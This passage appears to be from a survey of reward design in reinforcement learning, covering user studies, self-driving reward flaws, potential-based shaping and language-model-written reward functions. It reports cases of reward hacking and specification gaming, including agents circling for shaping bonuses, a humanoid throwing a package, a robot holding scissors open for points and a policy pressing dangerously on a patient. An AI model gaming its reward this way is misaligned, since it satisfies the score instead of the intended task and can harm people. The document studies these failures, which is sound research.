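Even this trip takes luck, because the agent has only a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. It would need 17 meals to do better than staying put, even though by the real goal the trip is worth 9 and staying put is worth nothing.

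P25's function went wrong because it gave water a reward of 0.3. Water matters in this world only because it lets the agent eat, but the function rewarded the agent for every step it stayed there. P25's ranking of the four states did not cause the problem. The function $[-1.0, -0.9, -0.95, 1.0]$ ranks them in the same order, and under it the same trip scores −8.1, higher than the −24.3 for staying at the water.

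Knowing about the danger wasn't always enough to avoid it. P23 said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the agent to stay at the water collecting reward instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own function, $[-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]$, gave 0.5 for that state. It worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. By the same rough arithmetic, the agent needs four meals to make a trip to food three steps away worthwhile, but ten if the food is nine steps away, which is slightly more than it can expect.

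The researchers had told everyone what counted, so missing information about the intent can't explain these failures. Much of the difficulty was accidental, in Brooks's terms, because it came from having to turn a simple wish into numbers for a learner to add up. An artifact that spared people this step could reduce the burden.

The study covers only one toy world and one hour's work. Participants also did worse on the larger grid, where 4 of the first 12 succeeded, compared with 10 of the 18 who later used the smaller one. Nearly all the participants (97%) added shaping, extra rewards intended to guide learning, although they didn't need it. But a $10 bonus for the agents with the best cumulative performance gave them a reason to try to speed up learning.

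Reading a finished reward function is hard too. Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and asked which one better matched an expert's preferences. Without help, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the outcome. With an alignment score, they picked the better one at least 93% of the time, but someone first had to rank 12 runs to produce the score.

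### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

Trial and error can also tailor a reward function to the algorithm the designer is using. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. In their study, 22 participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a function that did clearly better than their final choice on at least one of three standard algorithms.

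P20 was an extreme case. With an algorithm called DDQN, one function that P20 tried and dropped kept the agent fed for about 28 of the 200 steps in an average training run. The function P20 submitted kept it fed for less than one. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since a discarded function had to outperform the submitted one on only one of the three algorithms. The researchers also did not rerun the participants' own setups, and P20's final choice may have suited the one P20 was using.

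A larger computer experiment supports the finding. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same world, changing one setting of the learning algorithm at a time, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did over the whole of training. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Part of this difference reflects how fast agents learn rather than whether the reward is right. Still, a team that changes its algorithm may have to tune its reward again, which makes a reward function harder to reuse than an ordinary program.

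Booth and colleagues suggest writing two reward functions, one that states the problem and one that helps the algorithm learn, as a shaping potential does. The first could then stay the same when the algorithm changes.

Reward weights don't always have to be exact. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tests rewards for simulated arm movements. In a choice-reaction task, varying the distance weight across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, as long as the reward had no effort penalty. In a target-tracking task, any bonus between 0.125 and 1 worked well. But too large an effort penalty could make the simulated person fail the task. The paper turns these results into guidelines that could spare later designers much of the unstructured searching, although they may still need a few rounds of adjustment.

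### Rewards for self-driving cars

In Hungry Thirsty the correct reward was available from the start. Nobody has a correct reward for driving, which would have to balance progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, passenger comfort and the interests of people outside the car. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 research papers on attempts to write one. They examined ten in detail, often by writing to the researchers, and nine of those had enough information for a simple test.

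The test compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score. For example, if a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing, it ends with 3 points, while the parked car has none.

A stricter test asks how much risk a reward function tolerates. Let $G$ be the return of a trip and $p$ the chance of arriving safely. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

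$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{safe}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

With the returns from the earlier driving example, 10 for a safe trip, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, this gives $p = 5/6$. Driving therefore scores as well as parking even with one crash for every five safe trips. Lowering that rate to one crash per 100,000 safe trips would require a crash penalty of a million points.

None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by the researchers' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. Even the strictest would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often. One of the nine was for a racing video game, though, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

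Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. A car that is still learning crashes often, and a severe penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Very large penalties can also cause trouble because some algorithms limit rewards to a fixed range.

The reward functions in 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. These rules of thumb can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

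All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the cars' learned behaviour, and they suspect that designers had already seen such behaviour and tuned it away. If so, the designers' observation supplied part of the specification that the reward lacked, but it protects only against faults they can see. The nine reward functions date from 2017 to 2020, so they are evidence about how researchers wrote rewards then, not about the cars now on the road.

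### Are goals easier to write than rewards?

One alternative to weights is to state a goal, a list of facts that should be true at the end. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared the two methods with fifteen people who were not AI experts. The participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward, trying to reproduce the behaviour they had seen. To write a reward, they assigned scores to combinations of a fact and an action, such as leaving the task while holding the suitcase.

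The researchers expected goals to be more accurate than rewards, but participants got 17.8% of the goals right and 46.7% of the rewards. The most common mistake in the goals was to include facts that were true during the task but not at the end. For example, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end. They were describing a procedure, which is easier to express as a reward than as a list of final facts.

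The researchers then ran two variations. In one, the videos showed when facts stopped being true. In the other, participants saw only the suitcase task and scored facts without actions.

| Version | Participants | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 15 | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Clearer videos | 5 | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Suitcase task, scores for facts alone | 15 | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

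With the clearer videos, goals came out slightly ahead, with 11 correct specifications to 10. The clearer videos seem to have removed most of the errors in the goals, which suggests that the presentation had caused them. But with only five participants, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

In the original version, participants rated the workload of writing goals at 9.4 out of 20, compared with 12.7 for rewards, and took about 1.8 times as long to write the rewards. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier, even though they got fewer than half as many goals right as rewards. A developer who chose the method that users preferred or finished faster would have picked the one with the higher error rate. In the spacecraft study by Muslimani and colleagues, workload instead fell as success rose, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

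The finding that amateurs could write rewards about as well as goals doesn't contradict the experts' poor results in Hungry Thirsty. The amateurs' tasks had six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness. Each amateur's reward also had to reproduce only one behaviour, which they had just watched, whereas an expert's reward had to work in all 12 layouts of food and water. As Rani and colleagues acknowledge, their agents could not get stuck in loops, so the tasks could not reveal the kind of mistake that kept P25's agent at the water.

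## Shaping potentials that leave the goal unchanged

For many tasks the simplest reward is *sparse*, meaning the robot gets it only for succeeding. The table-clearing robot might earn 1 point only once every dish is in the sink. This lets the robot choose its method, but every failed run scores zero, so the robot has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds by accident, which can take too long. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, gave simulated robot arms sparse rewards for tasks such as opening a window, and in many runs the arm never reached the goal.

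Designers therefore often add shaping rewards for progress, as nearly all the experts did in Hungry Thirsty. The obvious method, a bonus for each step toward the goal, can fail badly.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. As Klassen (2016) recounts in a lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On every circle, it collected the reward while heading towards the goal.

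Klassen illustrates the problem with an example in which each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects unlimited reward, while one that goes to the goal gets a little over 100 and stops. Subtracting 3 points for each step back solves the problem, because a step forward and a step back then lose 2 points in total, as they did without the bonus.

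### Why the bonuses cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper from which Klassen's lecture takes its title, found the general form of this repair. The designer rates how promising each state is with a shaping potential $\Phi$. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the training program adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward, where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor that the task uses. Their theorem is that the best policies under the new reward are exactly the best policies under the old one, whatever numbers the designer chose.

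The proof only requires adding up the extra rewards. Over a run of $N$ steps they come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) \;=\; \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts the same amount, so the sum telescopes: the terms between the first and last states cancel. If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ approaches zero as $N$ grows. The shaped return is then $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$, the original return minus the potential of the starting state. The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies therefore remain nearly optimal too.

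Suppose an agent can move between two states, A and B, with $\Phi(A)=0$, $\Phi(B)=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Moving from A to B adds $0.9\times1-0=0.9$. Moving back adds $0.9\times0-1=-1$, but this comes a step later, so it is discounted to −0.9. The round trip therefore adds nothing, however often the agent repeats it.

Without the discount factor, the rewards no longer cancel. If a programmer used $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ instead, the move to B would earn 1 and the move back would still count for −0.9. The first round trip would earn 0.1 and later ones smaller amounts, so the loop would again be worth repeating.

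Designers have other ways to prevent loops, such as rewarding each milestone only once. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which runs score best. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when the designer knows nothing about the environment.

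### Advice without authority

Designers often mix the definition of success with advice on how to achieve it. With a potential, the reward defines success and the advice goes in the potential, where mistakes can't change which policy is best. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, checked this with four potentials in a world with three states. One potential was deliberately misleading, with values 10 to 20 times as large as the rewards, but the best policy was the same every time.

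The cancellation also means that a potential can't add anything to the goal. Suppose an engineer remembers the owner's crossword and sets the potential to 1 while it is on the table and 0 once it is in the bin. Assume there is no discounting and that the potential drops to 0 when the run ends. A robot that bins the crossword loses a point immediately, and one that leaves it alone loses the same point at the end. The robot therefore has no reason to spare the crossword unless the reward itself covers it, so the goal is as hard to state as before. No potential would have corrected the self-driving rewards that ranked a crash above a parked car.

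Whether this relocation reduces the burden depends on the baseline. Compared with an ordinary bonus, it requires the same knowledge from the designer and one extra subtraction in the code, and it removes a whole class of exploitable mistakes. This meets the definition of a reduction, since the risk falls and the work stays about the same. It also contradicts the premise that optimisation finds mistakes wherever they lie. The shaped and original returns differ only by a constant, so a policy that scores higher on one must score higher on the other, and optimisation cannot exploit errors in the potential.

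Designing a potential takes more work than using the sparse reward alone. The extra work is worthwhile only if it shortens training or makes a task learnable that otherwise wouldn't be. Someone who believes that difficulty is constant could also argue that advice on reaching a goal was never part of the intent, so any saving is in accidental difficulty. But the specification burden includes the risk of loops like the one in the bicycle example.

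The benefit also depends on designers using the method. In his lecture, Knox repeats the Hungry Thirsty study's advice to keep shaping separate from the reward for the goal. His rule is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." A team that does this can plot the two separately during training and see whether the system is getting better at the task or only at collecting hints. Of the eight driving papers with shaping that he and his colleagues examined in detail, none described such a separation or used a recognised safe method. Only two acknowledged shaping the reward at all. Three reported their results as total reward, so their scores partly measured how well the car followed the hints.

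### Runs that end

The proof assumed that $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ approaches zero, but most training runs stop after a limited number of steps. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the leftover potential can then reverse the agent's preferences, because the agent's actions help determine where the run ends.

In his example an agent chooses between two final states.

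| Final state | Original reward | Potential | Shaped reward, starting from potential 0 | With $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | $1{,}000\gamma$ | 900 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | $100+10\gamma$ | 109 |

The second state is better by the original reward, but the agent prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that fails because the same imbalance can arise one step sooner. He instead treats the potential as zero in whatever state a run stops, even if the time limit cut it off. The last step then removes all the potential the agent has accumulated.

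Hounwanou and colleagues drop the leftover term from their proof, arguing that it vanishes over time, but the best policy in their three-state world finishes in two steps, before that can happen. Their check succeeded because of the potentials they happened to pick. Finishing is worth 0.9, and staying at the start forever is worth −1. With a potential of −3 in the final state and 0 elsewhere, finishing would be worth $0.9-0.81\times3=-1.53$, and the agent would do better never to leave. Their full system limits potentials to positive values, which rules out this case, but shaping could still change which of two endings the agent prefers, as in the example Grześ describes.

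### Potentials that slow learning

The theorem concerns the best policy, but training may stop long before the agent finds it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates two questions: whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original, and whether the shaped problem is easier to solve. Theorists have answered the first for several kinds of shaping but have made much less progress on the second.

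Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials can substantially reduce learning time. One of their tests was a grid in which each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the moves remaining, which they calculated by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. This estimate required no detailed knowledge of the best route.

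*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains both how potentials help and how they can hurt. Many learning algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the total future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose Q-values for each state $s$ start out higher by $\Phi(s)$, and proves that the same experiences change both tables by the same amounts. The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between the Q-values within a state, as they do in nearly all common methods.

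A potential is therefore equivalent to a first guess about how good each state is. The agent eventually corrects a bad guess through experience, but Wiewiora warns that if the initial values are too low, the time it needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

Even an ideal potential can fail for this reason. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tests one on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state under the best policy. Every best action then earns a shaped reward of 0, and every other action earns less. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0.01, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had still not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. If the values start too high, an action's estimated value drops once the agent tries it, so the agent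 has to try them all. If they start too low, the estimate for the first mediocre action rises above those of the untried ones, and the agent keeps repeating it.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. The right constant depends on the initial Q-values and the reward per step, not on what anyone wants from the system, so choosing it adds accidental difficulty. On Cart Pole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, constants that lowered every step's reward or left it unchanged sped up learning, while those that raised it left performance close to zero.

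The constant can also cause problems because final states must have zero potential. In a version of the grid where the agent lost 1 point per step, the recommended constant lowered the potential of every non-final state by about 20. The final potential stayed at zero, so ending a run earned about 20 extra points wherever it ended. Some agents got stuck returning to a place where an earlier run had timed out. They would eventually have found the real goal, but not before training ended.

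Discounting can also penalize progress. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that moves from a state of potential 0.90 to one of 0.95 receives a shaping reward of $0.9\times0.95-0.90=-0.045$. The telescoping sum guarantees that this evens out over a whole run, but a learner in its first few thousand steps has not yet seen that happen.

Experiments in *RECREG* (2026), a paper on training agents under safety rules, show how much the choice of potential matters. In a small grid world, an automatically generated potential made one algorithm slightly unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. With a second algorithm, the same shaping led the agent to the safest policy available, which earned no reward. A different shaping scheme, also inspired by potentials, improved learning with both algorithms. An engineer would have had to run the experiment to know which scheme to use.

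### Advice from AI models

Writing a good potential usually takes an expert. But if errors in the potential don't change the goal, a source that is unreliable but cheaper than an expert may be good enough. Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested this with small vision-language models, which process both images and text. Each model received pairs of images of a robot arm at work and a short description of the goal, then picked the image that showed more progress. A network trained on these choices supplied the potential. For comparison, the researchers also added the output of such a network directly to the sparse reward as an ordinary bonus.

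| Task | Correct choices by the model | Effect as a potential | Effect as a direct bonus |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster learning | Similar gain |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster learning | Similar gain |

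A model that always picked the first image would be right 49.5% of the time, so some of this advice was very weak. The error rate also didn't predict the damage from a direct bonus. The bonus interfered with the burner task, where 70.2% of the choices were correct, but helped with the window task, where only 54.7% were. Used as a potential, the same kind of advice helped in all five tasks. For pressing the button, it worked better than a detailed hand-written reward that used information hidden from the agent.

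In two further tasks the model's choices were no better than chance, but the potential still gave a slight improvement over the sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. When the program got every comparison wrong, the agents tended to start more slowly than agents without shaping, but they still learned to open the door and ended up ahead. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even bad advice may have made the agents explore more efficiently. Most of these results rest on five training runs per method, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain, but the failures of the direct bonus are consistent with the theorem.

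Here a vision-language model produced the advice an expert would otherwise have written, and people supplied only the sparse reward and a sentence describing the goal. The sparse reward was easy to write because the simulator tracked the exact position of every object. A household robot would need some way to recognise a clean table, and the model's advice would not be reliable enough for that.

Language models can also score progress from text descriptions, and Hounwanou and colleagues designed their system to use such scores as a potential. They switched the shaping off in their training experiment because querying the language model about twice per step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The experiment therefore does not test whether the scores speed up learning, but it shows that computing them can take longer than the training they are meant to shorten.

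The theorem is harder to apply when the system being trained is a language model. The state is then the text so far, and a potential can rate how promising an unfinished answer looks. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends keeping such a potential fixed, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes with the policy. Müller and Kudenko updated theirs during training, relying on a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that changing potentials can be safe. The telescoping argument still works only if the amount added when the agent enters a state matches the amount subtracted when it leaves.

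Common training methods for language models break the match in other ways. *TACO* (2026), which rewards language models for useful steps when they use software tools, applies its progress signal to whole answers and rescales it against other answers in the same group. The paper therefore uses the theorem to argue that the design is sound, but doesn't claim a guarantee for the whole system. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses an ideal potential only as a model of good step-by-step feedback, since nobody knows the true value of a half-finished proof. Without the exact form, a mistake in the hints may again change which behaviour scores best, so developers have to check the hints as carefully as the goal.

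## Reward code written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have had language models write whole reward functions as code, including the part that defines the goal. The model then does the step at which most people failed in Hungry Thirsty, which is turning what someone wants into numbers for a learner to add up. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, divides the process into five stages.

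1. A language model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. A program throws out candidates that don't run. Some methods also reject candidates that rate known failures above known successes.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining candidate.
4. A score or a judge rates each policy.
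5. The search keeps the best candidate, or several, and the language model revises it using a report on how training went. The new candidates then go through the same stages.

In one run from the study, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions. All eight ran, but the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The search kept the best function and showed the model how the values of that function's terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then revised the function.

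### Eureka

According to *R^2E* (2026), the earliest systems of this kind relied heavily on task-specific templates, worked examples and human feedback. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) dropped the templates and examples. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a task description and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available measurements. They also supplied a *fitness function* $F$, which scores a finished policy. Eureka searches for the reward function $R$ that maximises $F(\mathcal{A}(R))$, where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy produced by training on $R$. One run tried 16 candidates in each of five rounds and took less than a day on eight graphics processors (GPUs).

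Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka had an advantage because its search had been guided by the same score used in the comparison, but the human rewards also had one, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them.

Ma and colleagues also started some Eureka searches from the human-written reward. This worked better than either the human reward or Eureka alone on every task they tried, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them. If so, much of the difficulty Eureka removes is accidental, in Brooks's sense.

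### What people still supply

Someone still has to write the description and the fitness function. The benchmarks' designers had already written both for Eureka's tasks, and many of the fitness functions are one-line tests.

| Task | What the fitness function checks |
|---|---|
| Open a cabinet | The door's position is beyond 0.39 |
| Take the cap off a pen | Five times the distance from cap to pen exceeds 1.5 |
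| Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | The spout is within 0.05 of the bucket |

These tests are much easier to write than a full reward, but they can leave out most of the task. A robot could pass the kettle test without pouring any water. The descriptions can be wrong too. Two of the door tasks are described as closing an open door, but their printed tests require opposite results. When a description conflicts with its test, the search favours whatever passes the test.

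Even a correct test of success may not measure how the robot succeeds. In *RDA*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact and push it gently to a target. Eureka received the same instruction but ranked candidates by success alone, and its humanoid threw the package. A throw and a push can produce identical numbers, so the language model had no evidence that anything needed fixing.

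Their own system, RDA, replaces the success score with a vision-language model that watches videos of each policy. The model divides the instruction into subtasks, rates the policy on each one and describes what went wrong. On the humanoid tasks, RDA's policies succeeded about as often as Eureka's and followed the instructions better. Another AI model judged how well the policies followed the instructions, also from video, so it could miss the same errors as RDA's model.

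Other researchers have also tried to do without a score. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) assumes that none is available during the search, for example because human experts would have to judge every policy. Instead, AI models pick the best racing agent, and a person can add written comments. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) argues that earlier methods still need a measure of success that people define in advance, and proposes a framework without one.

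A judge needs evidence as well as instructions. In the benchmark study, some camera angles hid the task's outcome, but the AI judge scored the clips anyway. People noticed the problem and had the clips rendered again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* therefore recommends giving judges any measurements they can't read from a video, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed.

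### Six methods and thirty design choices

Researchers have published many variants of the loop, each tested in its own way. The benchmark study compares six of them on 21 tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four task suites. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another.

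The researchers then tested 30 design choices, some from earlier papers and some their own. Only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model a history of four turns;
- summarising the feedback it receives;
- using task success as the score;
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most of its own reward during training.

The researchers started from RDA, tried 24 configurations, and arrived at a method that adds five choices to it. The new method ranked above every published method except REvolve, although its searches never used the benchmark score. When the researchers switched its ranking signal from the AI judge to the benchmark's own reward, it ranked first overall. A good score therefore still helps, at least when the same benchmark measures the result. The researchers had also used benchmark results to choose among the 24 configurations, so the score influenced even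 the version that never used it during a search.

In the study, revising a reward did not make it more like the benchmark's hand-written one, as measured by a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. On the robot-arm tasks, this distance rose slightly over five rounds of revision, and rewards closer to the benchmark's did not train better policies. The search finds rewards that work for training, which is different from recovering a statement of the goal.

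### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the study's authors checked whether high scores meant good behaviour by rating 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally, that is, as they expected. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

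| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark, probably because they couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark scores were higher because the benchmark rewarded upright forward movement that the raters didn't consider walking.

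Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, which is supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural. This is at least partly a flaw in the reference reward, because the researchers scripted two policies, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much.

In an Assistax task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on Assistax's other reward, which is based on human preferences. Information that could have exposed the problem was available, but the reference reward did not reflect it well enough.

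Two raters who helped write the paper are a small and unrepresentative sample, and they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Even so, few people are likely to want a robot that presses that hard. The AI judge was not a dependable alternative. Among high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. The benchmark is imperfect, so part of that gap may not be the judge's error.

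### How often generated rewards fail

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted failures among rewards generated for 20 two-handed manipulation tasks. They compared Eureka with URDP, a later method that tunes the numbers in a reward more efficiently.

| Failure | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specification gaming: high reward, failed task | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Optimisation collapse: no useful learning | 21.2% | 12.6% |

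In one case of gaming, a reward for open scissors led the robot to hold them slightly open and collect points without finishing the task. In a case of collapse, the language model rewarded the upward speed of a pot the robot was supposed to lift, and the signal was so noisy that the robot learned nothing.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 53% of experts' functions that failed in Hungry Thirsty, because the tasks and the standard were different. They also include only gaming that the success test could detect, so a humanoid that throws its package to the right place would count as a success.

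Yang and colleagues try to prevent such failures before any training on the new task. They varied the weights of reward terms on 14 tasks, recorded the effects on success, and built a map of which terms cause which results. A language model uses the map to leave out misleading terms. The average success rate on six new tasks was 85% without any revision. When a language model guessed the map from the task description instead, the rate was 9%, so the useful information came from the experiments.

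Building the map took 4,200 training runs, or about 50 hours on eight GPUs. Eureka needed four rounds of revision for each new task, at about an hour per round, so by a rough calculation the map saves time overall after 13 tasks. That calculation leaves out the work of collecting the reward terms, which the researchers did with Eureka and URDP. The map also can't be used for anything its terms don't cover, such as the behaviour of liquids.

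Better instructions can prevent some failures with less effort, since people can write them once and reuse them. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, an agent in a small grid world has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so it walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Rewards written in a single attempt led to 58.3% success on average, revised ones to 97.6%, and a hand-written one to 100%. But the revised rewards also benefited from warnings about common mistakes. When the researchers put the same warnings and full documentation into the first prompt, revision brought no statistically clear gain for any of three language models on either of two tasks.

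The revision loop can also do harm when the score is missing. The same system had no success test for simulated running, so it recorded every attempt as a failure. High reward without any recorded success triggered its reward-hacking alarm in every round, and the language model responded by removing reward terms that had been working.

### Searching against the score

The loop uses computing time to replace much of the skilled work of coding and tuning a reward. The studies report success rates and training budgets instead of hours of human work, so nobody knows how much work this saves. The saving should be largest where a simulator already tracks everything that matters and success is easy to test.

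The new risk comes from searching over candidate rewards. An engineer who tunes a reward by hand can use a success test as an independent check. Once the search loop ranks candidates by that test, it is optimizing for the test, so someone has to find another check, such as the human ratings in the benchmark study.

Suppose one candidate reward in fifty leads to a trick that scores higher than honest work. Someone who tries a single reward has a 2% chance of getting the trick. If the candidates are independent, a search through 40 has a $1-0.98^{40}$ chance, or about 55%, of finding it at least once, and will then select it. A search also makes failures that the score detects less likely, because it needs only one good candidate, and about a third of Eureka's rewards failed in one of the two ways that Yang and colleagues counted. Real candidates aren't independent, since later ones are revisions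 of earlier ones, but a search should still make the trick more likely and detectable failures less likely.

An engineer's test for the dining table might check only that no dishes remain on it, so a robot that also throws away the crossword would get a full score. An engineer who wrote the reward by hand would have watched some of the trained policies and might have noticed the problem, as Knox and colleagues suspect the designers of self-driving cars did. A loop that ranks candidates by score alone removes this check.

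People can rejoin the process without programming. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic report on training with a person's everyday-language comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. They generated one reward per round instead of 16, so the person had less to watch. Twenty students then compared the result with the best humanoid from the automatic search, and a large majority preferred the one trained with comments, which had a safer and steadier gait. It also ran a little more slowly, so the automatic search would have ranked it lower, because the fitness function for that task measured only speed.

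## Treating a written reward as evidence of intent

A robot normally optimises its reward function exactly as written, even if the designer left something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer wrote it with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what she wants in those situations but weak evidence of what she wants in others.

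In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, and writes a reward that favours dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so the value her reward gives it is arbitrary, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it. But there was no lava where Alice tested the robot, so she could have written the same reward whether or not she wanted the robot to avoid it. A robot with a record of where she tested it can infer that her reward is not evidence of what she wants it to do about lava.

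### Inferring the true reward

The inference assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the places where they test them. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w$ a candidate for the weights she really wants, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi), \qquad P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w).$$

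In the first formula, the better a reward's behaviour is by Alice's true standard, the more likely she is to write that reward. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable she is. At zero she writes rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always picks the best. The second formula uses Bayes' rule to give the probability of each candidate for her true standard after seeing what she wrote. $P(w)$ is the candidate's probability before seeing it.

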